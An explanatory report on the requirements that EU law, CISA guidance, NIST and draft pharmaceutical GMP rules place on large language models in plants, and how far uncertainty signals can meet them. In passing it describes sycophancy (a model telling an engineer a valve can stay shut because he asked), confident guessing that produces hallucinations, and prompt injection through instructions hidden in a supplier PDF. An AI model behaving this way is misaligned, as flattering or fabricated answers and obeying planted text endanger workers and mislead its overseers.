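# Trustworthiness requirements for large language models in safety-critical industry, and how far uncertainty signals can meet them

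## Industrial uses of LLMs and the basic terms of safety engineering

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next, using patterns learned from a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Companies that operate factories, power grids, pharmaceutical plants and vehicle assembly lines want to use LLMs for engineering paperwork, fault-finding and planning. A wrong answer there can injure someone, let an attacker in or stop production, so laws, regulators and technical standards set conditions on their use. One proposed way to meet these conditions is to measure how uncertain each output is and pass the uncertain ones to a person. Evaluating this proposal requires some terms from both machine learning and safety engineering, because the two fields developed largely separately.

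### How an LLM produces text

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In a step called sampling, the software around it picks one token at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text, and the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens, and at temperature zero it always picks the most probable one. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies explain in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that developers usually add this randomness deliberately, so that the same input does not always produce the same reply.

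LLMs often give varying replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove the variation. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City. The replies varied because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which changes with traffic, affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes the choice between two tokens with nearly equal scores. With arithmetic routines rewritten so that batch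 size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the modified software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. A plant that needs repeatable outputs for its auditors can therefore have them if it accepts slower processing, but if an output is wrong, the same error will be repeated every time.

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that an LLM states with confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. All three answers were made up, including an investment fund that supposedly trades on the New York Stock Exchange. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), describes asking an open model for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known. Three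 attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Sampling explains why the dates differed, but not why the model gave a date at all.

Kalai and colleagues give two reasons why LLMs make false statements. First, training on next-word prediction works well for anything with a pattern, such as spelling, but a fact that appears only once in the training text fits no pattern. In a simplified mathematical setting, they show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model that has had only this first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training reduces such errors. Second, most of the tests that developers compete on give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average by guessing. Many facts about industrial sites appear in the training text once or not at all, such as the torque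 for a particular flange or the reason somebody bypassed an interlock years ago.

Training on human ratings also introduces sycophancy, which *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, describes as a systematic tendency to agree with the user. An engineer who asks an LLM to confirm that a valve can stay shut is more likely to hear that it can.

### Safety, security and reliability

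Engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk, which everyday speech treats as interchangeable. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide from the two main international standards bodies for people who draft standards, gives the standard definitions. Harm is injury to people, or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a tank of flammable solvent. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event such as a leak happens, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the harm.

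Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where "tolerable" means what society currently accepts in the given context. Some risk remains in every product, so ISO/IEC describe the common belief that "safe" means protected from every hazard as a misunderstanding. An LLM's error rate therefore does not measure risk. One wrong answer in a hundred may be a nuisance in meeting minutes but intolerable in a plan for lifting a reactor vessel. Kalai and colleagues make the same point by comparing a made-up acronym with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator.

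Security means protecting information and the systems that hold it from attackers, so that both stay confidential, unaltered and available when needed. LLMs bring their own security problem, called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, for instance in a supplier's PDF.

Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval and under given conditions. A second entry expresses this ability as a probability over a stated period. For an LLM, the hard parts of the definition are "as required", because someone has to specify what counts as a right answer, and "given conditions", because a figure measured on last year's typed reports may not hold for this year's dictated ones.

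A system can have one of these properties and lack another. A dosing pump that runs for a decade without a fault is reliable, but it is unsafe if its specification is wrong and it delivers the wrong dose throughout. A machine that never starts is safe but useless. A security failure can also cause a safety failure, as when an intruder changes a pressure limit.

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment doing the right thing at the right moment. Omron's *What Is Functional Safety?* gives the example of a sensor that cuts the power to an electric motor before its windings overheat, and contrasts it with heat-resistant insulation on the same windings. The insulation protects against the same hazard, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't have to react to anything.

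The act of cutting the power is a safety function. Safety functions must be specified exactly, as an example in IEC (2022), an overview of the general functional-safety standard IEC 61508, shows. When the pressure in a particular vessel reaches 2.6 bar, a particular valve must open within 2 seconds to keep the vessel from bursting. Engineers then set a second requirement, safety integrity, which is how likely the function must be to work when needed. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest.

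The IEC's examples of safety-related systems include decision-support tools "where erroneous results affect safety". An LLM that only gives advice on an office screen can therefore fall within the scope of the IEC's functional safety standard, along with valves, relays and the computers that drive them.

### What an LLM can do at an industrial site

LLMs can fill roughly four roles at a plant, which differ in what could stop a wrong output from affecting the equipment. The examples here are illustrations, not records of actual deployments.

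Drafting engineering documents is the least risky role for an LLM. For example, an engineer might ask for a first version of the procedure for isolating a pump before repair, and the draft might leave out a drain valve. The engineer, the colleague who approves the procedure and the fitter at the pump all have time to notice the omission.

An operator who asks an LLM for advice during an alarm may have little time to check the answer. For example, if a level alarm sounds on a distillation column at night, the operator might ask which causes to check first, and the LLM would answer from the manuals. The operator still decides what to do, but has to decide within minutes, perhaps alone, and with the LLM's list already on the screen.

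In a third arrangement, the LLM acts through software tools, and the industry calls it an AI agent. For example, it reads a vibration report, closes a work order and postpones a bearing inspection by three months in the planning system, a change that takes effect whether or not anyone reads it.

Finally, an LLM could control equipment directly, for example by reading reactor temperatures and setting the cooling-water valve once a minute. A wrong output would then immediately set the valve to the wrong position.

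Most current industrial uses of LLMs are lower-risk. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. According to CISA and its partners, the AI near that equipment is usually a narrower predictive model, trained for instance to spot signs of a failing bearing. LLMs typically run on the business network, sometimes with data exported from the plant. The agencies urge caution with any AI that directly influences control, because trouble can escalate before operators are aware of it. Because LLMs hallucinate, the agencies say they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. An LLM that generates its reply token by token on a shared server may also be too slow for a safety function that has 2 seconds to open a valve.

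The legal duties also change with the LLM's role. A warning that an output is doubtful may be less useful when the LLM is in direct control, because nobody may have time to read it.

### Uncertainty signals

An uncertainty signal is a number or flag that accompanies an LLM output and is meant to show how likely the output is to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple one. They had a model answer each question twice, then showed it both answers and asked whether they were consistent. The system gave the first answer if they were and no answer otherwise. On 4,326 factual questions, this reduced wrong answers from all four models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it also withheld some correct answers. Other signals use token probabilities or the model's stated confidence.

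An LLM's answer can be uncertain because the model lacks knowledge or because the question is unclear. DNV, a company that certifies ships and energy installations, gives an example of missing knowledge in *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*. A model whose training data ended in 2023 is asked about the 2025 emission standards for shipping, and the remedy is to look up the answer. "Is this pump operating safely?" is an unclear question, which cannot be answered until someone specifies the conditions and defines "safely". DNV also describes a user asking what to do about a pig stuck in a pipe. In the oil and gas industry, a pig is an inspection device, but a general-purpose LLM may start giving advice about livestock. More knowledge does not make an unclear question clear, so someone has to ask what the user meant.

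Most signals reduce all this to one number, and experiments show that this makes the number less reliable. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Nakov, Panov and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 signals on five models, using 539 questions written in three versions each: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one missing so much context that the only sensible reply was to ask for clarification. Every signal was worse at separating good answers from bad when the second and third versions were included. Uncertainty readings were too high for questions with several acceptable answers, because a model that names a different correct answer each time looks undecided, and too low for unclear questions.

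That last result is the worrying one for a plant, because it means an LLM can show low uncertainty about a question that nobody could answer as written. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, found a related weakness. Errors were more common at high uncertainty when the question was clear, but for ambiguous questions, such as what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word (an anagram, or dyslexia), the error rate was much the same at any level of uncertainty. Both teams used general-knowledge questions and models that were no longer the strongest by the time they published, so the size of the effect on a current model reading maintenance reports is unknown. The underlying difficulty is that one number has to represent several different problems, and this does not depend on the model.

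A good uncertainty signal has two properties, calibration and discrimination, and a signal can have one without the other. Calibration means that stated confidence matches actual results, so 90 percent of the answers given with 90 percent confidence are correct. Discrimination is the ability to rank wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones. A model that is right eight times in ten and always reports 80 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the two wrong answers. A model that reports 99 percent for every right answer and 98 percent for every wrong one is badly calibrated, but a threshold between the two values would catch every error.

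### A running example: sorting maintenance requests

In this invented example, a chemical plant receives 10,000 written maintenance requests a year, or about 27 a day. An LLM labels each request urgent or routine, and the label determines how soon the maintenance team deals with it.

Suppose an operator writes that a pipe joint is weeping slightly and that he has wiped it down again, and the LLM labels the request routine, so the repair waits in the normal queue. If the pipe carries a flammable solvent, the leak may grow, ignite on something hot and burn people nearby. In a less serious case, a pump runs dry and the unit loses a day's production. The solvent is the hazard, and it was on the site long before the LLM. The wrong label raises the probability of harm by leaving the leak in place for longer.

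The opposite mistake is to label a flickering corridor light urgent, so that a fitter leaves a planned job to change a tube. One such mistake wastes an hour, but frequent ones also affect safety. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error. A crew that has answered forty urgent calls about light fittings will not hurry to the next one, which may be the solvent leak.

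The labelling resembles the decision-support tools on IEC's list. It is not a safety function in the sense of IEC 61508, because the plant's relief valves, gas detectors and automatic shutdowns work without it. However, the label moves a request up or down the queue before anyone has read the request, so the LLM is acting through software as well as advising.

The requests contain both sources of doubt. "Seal pot low on P-204B" is clear to anyone who knows what that pump handles, but the LLM may lack that information. "Pump making that noise again" doesn't specify which pump or which noise, and only the person who wrote it can supply those details.

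## What EU law and critical-infrastructure guidance require

Before the chemical plant lets an LLM sort its maintenance requests, it has to find out which rules cover that use. The broadest is the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which applies to AI in nearly every civilian industry. Its duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The Act covers every deployer located in the EU and every provider who supplies systems there, wherever the provider is based.

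*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It changed the definition of a safety component, postponed the strictest duties and ended the Act's direct application to machinery. Summaries written before that month are likely to mislead factories on all three points.

### Two routes to high-risk status

The strictest duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* begins with whether the software meets the Act's definition of an AI system and what purpose its provider specifies. Software built on an LLM clearly meets the definition, so classification usually depends on the purpose. The same model could be high-risk at a waterworks but not in the accounts department.

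One way an AI system can be classed as high-risk is through Annex III of the AI Act, a list of sensitive uses. Its second point covers AI meant as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble gives two examples: water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres. Annex III does not list chemical plants, drug factories or car plants, even those that handle dangerous materials.

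The other route covers products that EU law already regulates for safety, such as lifts, pressure vessels and equipment for explosive atmospheres. According to the European Commission's help site for the Act, a system on this route is high-risk only if it meets two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of such a product, or the product itself, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it before sale. An LLM that decided when a steam boiler should shut down could qualify as high-risk. Since the 2026 amendments, a product no longer meets the second condition if it needs outside assessment only for reasons other than safety, such as radio interference that doesn't affect safety.

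Both routes depend on the meaning of "safety component". A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. In 2026 European Union lawmakers added that a component fulfils a safety function only where its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. They also excluded AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, automation, convenience or quality control. Under the next paragraph of the Act, the exclusion does not apply to any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

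If a waterworks buys the maintenance-request sorter, the provider will probably describe it as a scheduling aid, which supports applying the exclusion. But a wrong label could leave a chlorine leak in the routine queue for a week, which is a reason not to apply it. The provider might reply that the gas detectors still work and that the label did not cause the leak. The Act does not settle how directly a failure has to endanger someone. A waterworks that relies on the exclusion should be able to show that no wrong label can delay an urgent repair for long, which is hard when people can write anything in a request.

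The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) give practical examples for regulated products. The Commission released them for comment in May 2026, two months before lawmakers adopted the new definition, so the examples may change.

The chemical plant's own sorter probably falls outside both routes, because chemical production is not on the infrastructure list and the sorter runs in office software that is not part of a regulated product. A sorting error could delay the response to a solvent leak, but the Act regulates listed uses and products and has no general category for dangerous sites. Workplace-safety and major-accident law still applies to the plant.

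### The exemption for narrow tasks

A system on the Annex III list can be exempt from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions (the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the wording in its online guide to the Act). The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to finished human work, checks for departures from past decisions, and preparatory tasks. It does not cover AI in regulated products.

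According to Freshfields, another law firm, narrow procedural tasks include turning unstructured data into structured data and classifying documents into predefined categories. A tool that files requests by building or by type of pump would easily fit this description. One that files them under "urgent" and "routine" also seems to fit, but it is harder to defend as procedural, because an urgency label is a judgement about danger and determines when someone goes to look. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the infrastructure list. A system is on that part of the list only if it is a safety component, so its provider would have to argue that a safety component poses no significant risk to safety.

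Splitting the software into several cooperating agents does little to help a provider avoid the high-risk classification. Freshfields report that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, only a genuinely separable component with purely procedural or preparatory functions may stay outside it. A provider that claims the exemption must also document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database. The law firm Cooley notes that the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments refused.

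### When a deployer becomes a provider

Most of the high-risk duties fall on providers. A plant operator can become a provider unintentionally, because under Article 25 a company that gives a general-purpose chatbot a high-risk purpose counts as the provider of the resulting system. The 2026 amendments require the original supplier to share technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. A supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that its product may not be turned into a high-risk system.

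This exception matters for uncertainty signals because some of them need the probability of each token, which the plant can obtain only if the supplier's software provides it. A waterworks that builds on a chatbot whose terms exclude high-risk uses would carry all the provider's duties and might have no right to the data it needs to meet them. The Act separately requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the supplier of the underlying model, covering the necessary information and technical access. The waterworks should therefore ask for token probabilities before it signs that agreement.

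### What the high-risk duties ask for

None of the main duties for high-risk AI systems requires a provider to attach an uncertainty figure to each output, though some could accommodate one more easily than others.

The European Commission's *Article 9* text requires providers to manage risk for as long as the system exists. They start with known and foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and the risk that remains has to be acceptable. The provider should first remove risks through design, then control those it cannot remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so the provider has to set the pass mark, which safety engineers call an acceptance criterion, before testing. For the sorter, the criterion might be that the LLM labels at most one urgent request in a hundred as routine.

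In Article 9, "probabilistic thresholds" are pass marks for the performance of the whole system. The phrase can confuse readers from uncertainty research, where a threshold is the signal value beyond which software withholds an output. A provider could include a rule for withholding doubtful labels among its risk controls, but would then need to test the LLM and the rule together against the pass mark.

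Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically over its lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* says the logs must help identify situations in which the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. Article 12 does not mention confidence or uncertainty, but a provider that calculates an uncertainty signal has good reason to log it. If a request about a solvent leak waits a week in the routine queue, investigators will want to know how uncertain the LLM's label was. Over a year, the logs could also show whether labels with high uncertainty were wrong more often, provided somebody records what each request turned out to be.

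The instructions for use must state how accurate the system was in tests, by which metrics, and what circumstances could make it less accurate. A warning that the sorter does worse on dictated requests, or on those full of local abbreviations, would help a plant more than one average for the whole system. The European Commission's *Article 13* text also requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret an output and use it appropriately. A provider could meet this requirement with an uncertainty signal, or by showing the words in the request that point to the label. A provider who supplies a score has to explain whether it is calibrated or only ranks requests, because a planner can't tell from the number alone.

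An uncertainty signal for each output fits best with the human oversight duty. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interpret its outputs correctly, disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation", and stop the system safely. A planner is unlikely to reverse a label without a reason to suspect it, and an uncertainty signal can provide that reason.

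Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. An uncertainty signal could worsen this bias if planners stop reading requests with low uncertainty. Since the article requires that people can oversee the system effectively, a provider needs evidence of how planners use the signal as well as how accurate it is. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

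The European Commission's *Article 15* text requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but specifies no number or preferred metric. A poorly chosen metric can hide a useless system. If 500 of the plant's 10,000 yearly requests were urgent, a program that labelled every request routine would be 95 percent accurate and miss all 500. A declaration of accuracy therefore needs to include the share of urgent requests that the system misses.

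An uncertainty signal lets the provider declare one more figure, the selective risk, which is the error rate among labels that go through without review. This figure means little without the coverage, the share of requests that the LLM handles alone, because a system that sends nearly everything to a planner can have a very low selective risk.

Article 15 also requires consistent performance, which is difficult for LLMs because their answers to the same request vary. A provider can test consistency by submitting each request several times. The amount of disagreement among the answers can also serve as an uncertainty signal.

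Robustness means coping with errors and faults, for which Article 15 of the EU AI Act suggests backup or fail-safe plans. For cybersecurity, providers must guard against manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. An uncertainty signal is weak evidence of security, because an attacker who can change a label may be able to change the signal too. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies shortcomings in how the Act deals with both. *Article 15*, a checklist for providers from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes documented accuracy, error rates and limits, and reports of tests under difficult or imperfect conditions, all of which concern the system as a whole.

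### Dates, machinery and unfinished standards

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, instead of the original dates of 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Every deployer must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use AI, whether or not its systems are high-risk. The amended wording does not require a company to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

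A high-risk system already in use on the relevant date is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. EU lawmakers specified in 2026 that this exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. They did not specify whether replacing the LLM inside a system counts as a significant change. It probably does if the new model makes different errors. Suppliers replace their models often, so the exemption may not last long for LLM systems. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which could affect a water utility that is part of a city government.

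The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, sets safety rules for equipment such as presses, packaging lines and industrial robots. Under the original AI Act, a machine with an AI safety component would have had to satisfy both laws in full. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Act's classification rule still applies to machinery, but most of its other provisions do not. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028 and provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Robot makers can therefore expect duties under the Machinery Regulation much like those in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. Whether uncertainty signals can help meet those duties will depend on how they are worded.

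Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to specify what words such as "appropriate" require. Once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a provider who follows that standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. These standards are late, which is the main reason lawmakers gave for moving the dates. CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards bodies, sent their draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) to their national members for comment in May 2026.

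Providers of AI for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance, so they can proceed despite the lack of standards, but they have to justify every target themselves. Some product manufacturers can also assess their own compliance if they follow the standards for their product. After the 2026 amendments, a manufacturer keeps that option for a product with high-risk AI only if it also follows harmonised standards, or official substitutes called common specifications, for all the AI requirements. If neither exists in time, the manufacturer will need an outside assessor.

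### The 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

The AI Act contains little that is specific to industrial control systems. Guidance published on 3 December 2025 addresses them directly. It comes from CISA and eight partner agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its disclaimer states that all actions under it are voluntary, but a plant can make parts of it binding on suppliers through contracts. The agencies encourage this and suggest, for example, that vendors should disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice.

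The agencies use the Purdue model, which sorts a plant's devices and computers into levels by their distance from the physical process. Level 0 is the sensors, valves and motors. At Level 1, local controllers act on the sensor readings, for instance by closing a valve when a tank is full. Level 2 is the supervisory software and operator screens for one process or production line, and Level 3 is the software for the whole site, including the database of past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks.

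In this scheme, LLMs typically run at Levels 4 and 5. The request sorter would be at Level 4 if it works inside the company's planning software. An LLM that advises an operator during an alarm would be closer to the process. The agencies list AI that supports operators' decisions at Level 3 but don't specify whether this includes LLMs.

The agencies' statement that LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions has no exception for an LLM that reports its uncertainty. The agencies define safety as functional safety, so the statement clearly covers an LLM that decides whether to override a high-pressure shutdown. Whether it covers an LLM that labels maintenance requests is less clear, since no shutdown depends on the label. A cautious plant could let the LLM move requests up the queue but let only a person decide that a reported leak can wait.

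The agencies also ask operators to "identify and deploy thresholds for defaulting back to non-AI systems", for example when outputs fall below performance or safety limits. Operators choose what to measure. The chemical plant could check a sample of labels each week and return to manual sorting if too many were wrong. It could also monitor the uncertainty signal. If average uncertainty doubled after a new production unit started up, the LLM would probably be receiving requests unlike those in its tests.

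The uncertainty signal can react sooner than a count of errors because it doesn't depend on finding out which labels were wrong. But it can stay low while errors rise, so it is safer as an additional trigger than as the only one. Planners also need to remain able to sort requests themselves, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI erodes manual skills.

The agencies also want operators to know how many false alarms to expect and how this number compares with the number of real cases. If 500 of the 10,000 requests are urgent and the LLM mislabels 5 percent of both the urgent and the non-urgent requests, it will correctly label 475 requests as urgent and wrongly label another 475 as urgent. Half of the urgent labels will be false alarms, even though the system is 95 percent accurate. In a fictional example about predicting generator failures, the agencies require that false alarms be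 rare and that alarms come with enough context to act on.

An uncertainty signal can reduce false alarms by flagging doubtful urgent labels for a planner to check before a fitter leaves another job. However, each check also interrupts the planner. If the signal is poor at distinguishing wrong labels from correct ones, most of the labels that planners review will be correct.

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes selected data out of the control network, and advise against giving an AI system a permanent connection into that network. An attacker who takes over the LLM then has no easy path to the controllers. However, the LLM works from older information and may lack the machine state, meaning current values such as the level in a tank. An uncertainty signal calculated from exported data would not show that the tank had filled up since the export.

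### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

CISA and its partners refer plants to the AI Risk Management Framework for the wider process of managing AI risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published this voluntary framework in 2023, and it applies to every sector. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It sets no acceptable error rate, so each plant has to decide how much risk it will tolerate.

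NIST recommends that organisations document the limits of a system's knowledge and demonstrate that it can fail safely when it operates beyond them. Average accuracy cannot demonstrate this, because failing safely requires detecting when a particular input is beyond those limits. An uncertainty signal that reliably rose on unfamiliar requests would be relevant evidence, and a plant could test for this by asking the LLM about equipment it has no information on.

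NIST also recommends reporting the uncertainty of test results, which is separate from the uncertainty of an output. A miss rate measured on 50 urgent requests is much less certain than one measured on 5,000, whatever uncertainty signal the LLM provides.

NIST writes profiles that adapt the framework to particular technologies or settings, including one for generative AI. CISA and its partners cite the general framework but do not name a profile for critical infrastructure. They also warn that current international AI standards suit office IT better than operational technology.

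| Requirement | Source | Legal force | Could an uncertainty signal serve as evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage risks and test against pass marks fixed in advance | AI Act, Article 9 | Binding for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (regulated products) | Partly, as a risk control, if the provider tests the LLM and the signal together |
| Record events automatically | AI Act, Article 12 | As for Article 9 | Partly; logged scores help monitoring, but the article doesn't require them |
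| Tell deployers how accurate the system is and help them interpret outputs | AI Act, Article 13 | As for Article 9 | Yes for interpreting outputs; no for overall accuracy |
| Enable people to oversee, override and stop the system | AI Act, Article 14 | As for Article 9 | Yes, with evidence that people use the signal well |
| Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | AI Act, Article 15 | As for Article 9 | Partly for accuracy, through selective risk and coverage; weak for cybersecurity |
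| Meet AI requirements for safety components in machinery | Machinery Regulation, as the Commission must amend it | Binding by 2 August 2028 | Depends on the wording of the new requirements |
| Keep LLMs out of safety decisions | CISA and partners | Voluntary | No |
| Set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems | CISA and partners | Voluntary | Yes, as one trigger alongside measured errors |
| Keep false alarms rare | CISA and partners | Voluntary | Partly; deferrals also take up staff time |
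| Push data out of the control network | CISA and partners | Voluntary | No |
| Fail safely beyond the limits of the system's knowledge | NIST framework | Voluntary | Yes, if the signal rises on unfamiliar inputs in tests |

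## Sector rules in medicines manufacturing, aviation and nuclear power

Drug makers, aircraft makers and nuclear operators answer to their own regulators as well as to general laws such as the EU AI Act. The medicines regulators' draft rules on AI are directly relevant to uncertainty signals because they mention both LLMs and confidence scores. They would not apply to aircraft factories or nuclear power stations, which have to work from their own regulators' texts.

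EU rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP) govern how companies make medicines and check them before sale. A proposed annex to these rules, Annex 22, covers AI. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, a working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted the annex with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), which links inspectorates in many countries. They released the draft for comment in July 2025.

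The annex would matter well beyond Europe. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) points out that factories exporting to the EU have to follow EU GMP wherever they are. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), from the drug makers' international association IFPMA, adds that the annexes are regulation, not just guidance, and that other countries may adopt this one through PIC/S.

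### What the draft excludes

PIC/S's *Annex 22* applies to AI in "critical" applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only static, deterministic models in these applications. A static model does not keep learning from new data while it is in use, and a deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. The annex therefore says that generative AI and LLMs "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Manufacturers may use LLMs for other work, provided that qualified staff are responsible for making sure the outputs are suitable.

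Much therefore depends on what counts as "direct". Suppose a vaccine factory uses an LLM to sort maintenance requests, as the chemical plant does, and a technician writes that a cold store is "reading a bit warm again". If the LLM labels the request routine, the vaccine may spoil over the weekend. The manufacturer could call that an indirect effect, because the cold store has its own temperature alarm and somebody checks the records before releasing the batch, but an inspector could reasonably disagree.

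The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, an industry body, raised this problem in its comments on the draft, objecting that the drafters never explain "direct impact" and that sorting every use into critical or non-critical oversimplifies a range of risks (ISPE, 2025). The drafters have considered changing the term. Ib Alstrup, the Danish medicines inspector who leads the drafting group, said in a December 2025 talk that the group might focus instead on uses where an error would do serious harm and be hard to detect, according to a summary in *Innovation and Regulation* (McGhee, 2026). The cold-store label would then count as high-risk if nobody was likely to notice the mistake before the vaccine spoiled. It is easier to investigate whether someone would notice a mistake than whether its effect is direct.

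### Fixed seeds, temperature zero and the determinism clause

An LLM that picks its tokens at random fails the determinism clause. A manufacturer might try to solve this by setting the temperature to zero or by fixing the seed, the starting value for the random-number generator. With a fixed seed, the model still picks tokens at random but uses the same series of random numbers each time.

Neither setting is enough on an ordinary shared server, where changes in traffic can alter the output, as the Thinking Machines experiment showed. Identical outputs also require the modified arithmetic from that experiment and an unchanging model, software and hardware. A manufacturer that runs a downloaded model on its own servers can meet these conditions, though the model will run somewhat more slowly. Its LLM would then be static, and deterministic in the sense of the clause.

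The PIC/S draft would probably still exclude an LLM whose output is repeatable. It names LLMs separately, makes no exception for repeatable output, and doesn't mention seeds or temperature. The sentence about LLMs begins with "Following the above", so a manufacturer could argue that the exclusion depends on the determinism clause and no longer applies once an LLM satisfies it. That argument is weak support for a production system that an inspector can stop.

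Determinism also has limited safety benefits. It lets an inspector repeat a test and get the same result, and it lets an investigator reproduce the output that led to a bad batch. But the clause doesn't ensure consistency in practice, because people rarely word the same request the same way twice. A deterministic LLM could label "cold store 2 warm again" urgent every time and "cold store 2 is warm again" routine every time.

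Repeatability can remove an uncertainty signal that relies on disagreement among repeated answers, because an LLM that always gives the same reply produces no disagreement to measure. Using a fixed list of ten seeds would avoid this problem, provided the arithmetic is also repeatable. The ten replies could differ from one another, but rerunning the test would produce the same ten.

### What the draft requires of the models it admits

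Whether an LLM could meet the rest of the annex is hypothetical while the exclusion stands, but the answer matters if the drafters relax the exclusion. An LLM that runs on the manufacturer's own servers and chooses between two labels could meet most of the clauses. An LLM that a supplier hosts, or that writes free text, would have difficulty meeting several.

The requirement to describe the model's inputs is probably the hardest for any LLM to meet. PIC/S requires a process expert to approve a full description of the data the model will receive, including "all common and rare variations". Such a list would be long but feasible for a camera system that checks vials for cracks and particles, whereas nobody could list everything a technician might type into a text box. ISPE raised a similar objection to the requirement that test data cover the "full sample space", because an inspector might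 take this to mean every possible input. The vaccine factory could narrow the range of inputs with a form that has separate fields for the equipment, the reading and the fault, but simpler software than an LLM might then be enough.

The expert must also divide the inputs into subgroups where relevant, for example by site, equipment or type of defect. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari gives an example of why this matters. A drug maker used an AI tool to read reports of deviations, meaning departures from approved procedure, and propose a risk level for each. The quality team approved every classification, and each one looked reasonable. When Bhandari and the drug maker compared several months of results by site, they found that the tool had never rated a deviation at one site as high-risk. The tool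 had learned from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When a report didn't contain words from the tool's training, such as "sterile", the tool rated the event low or at most medium, and some of those events should have been rated high.

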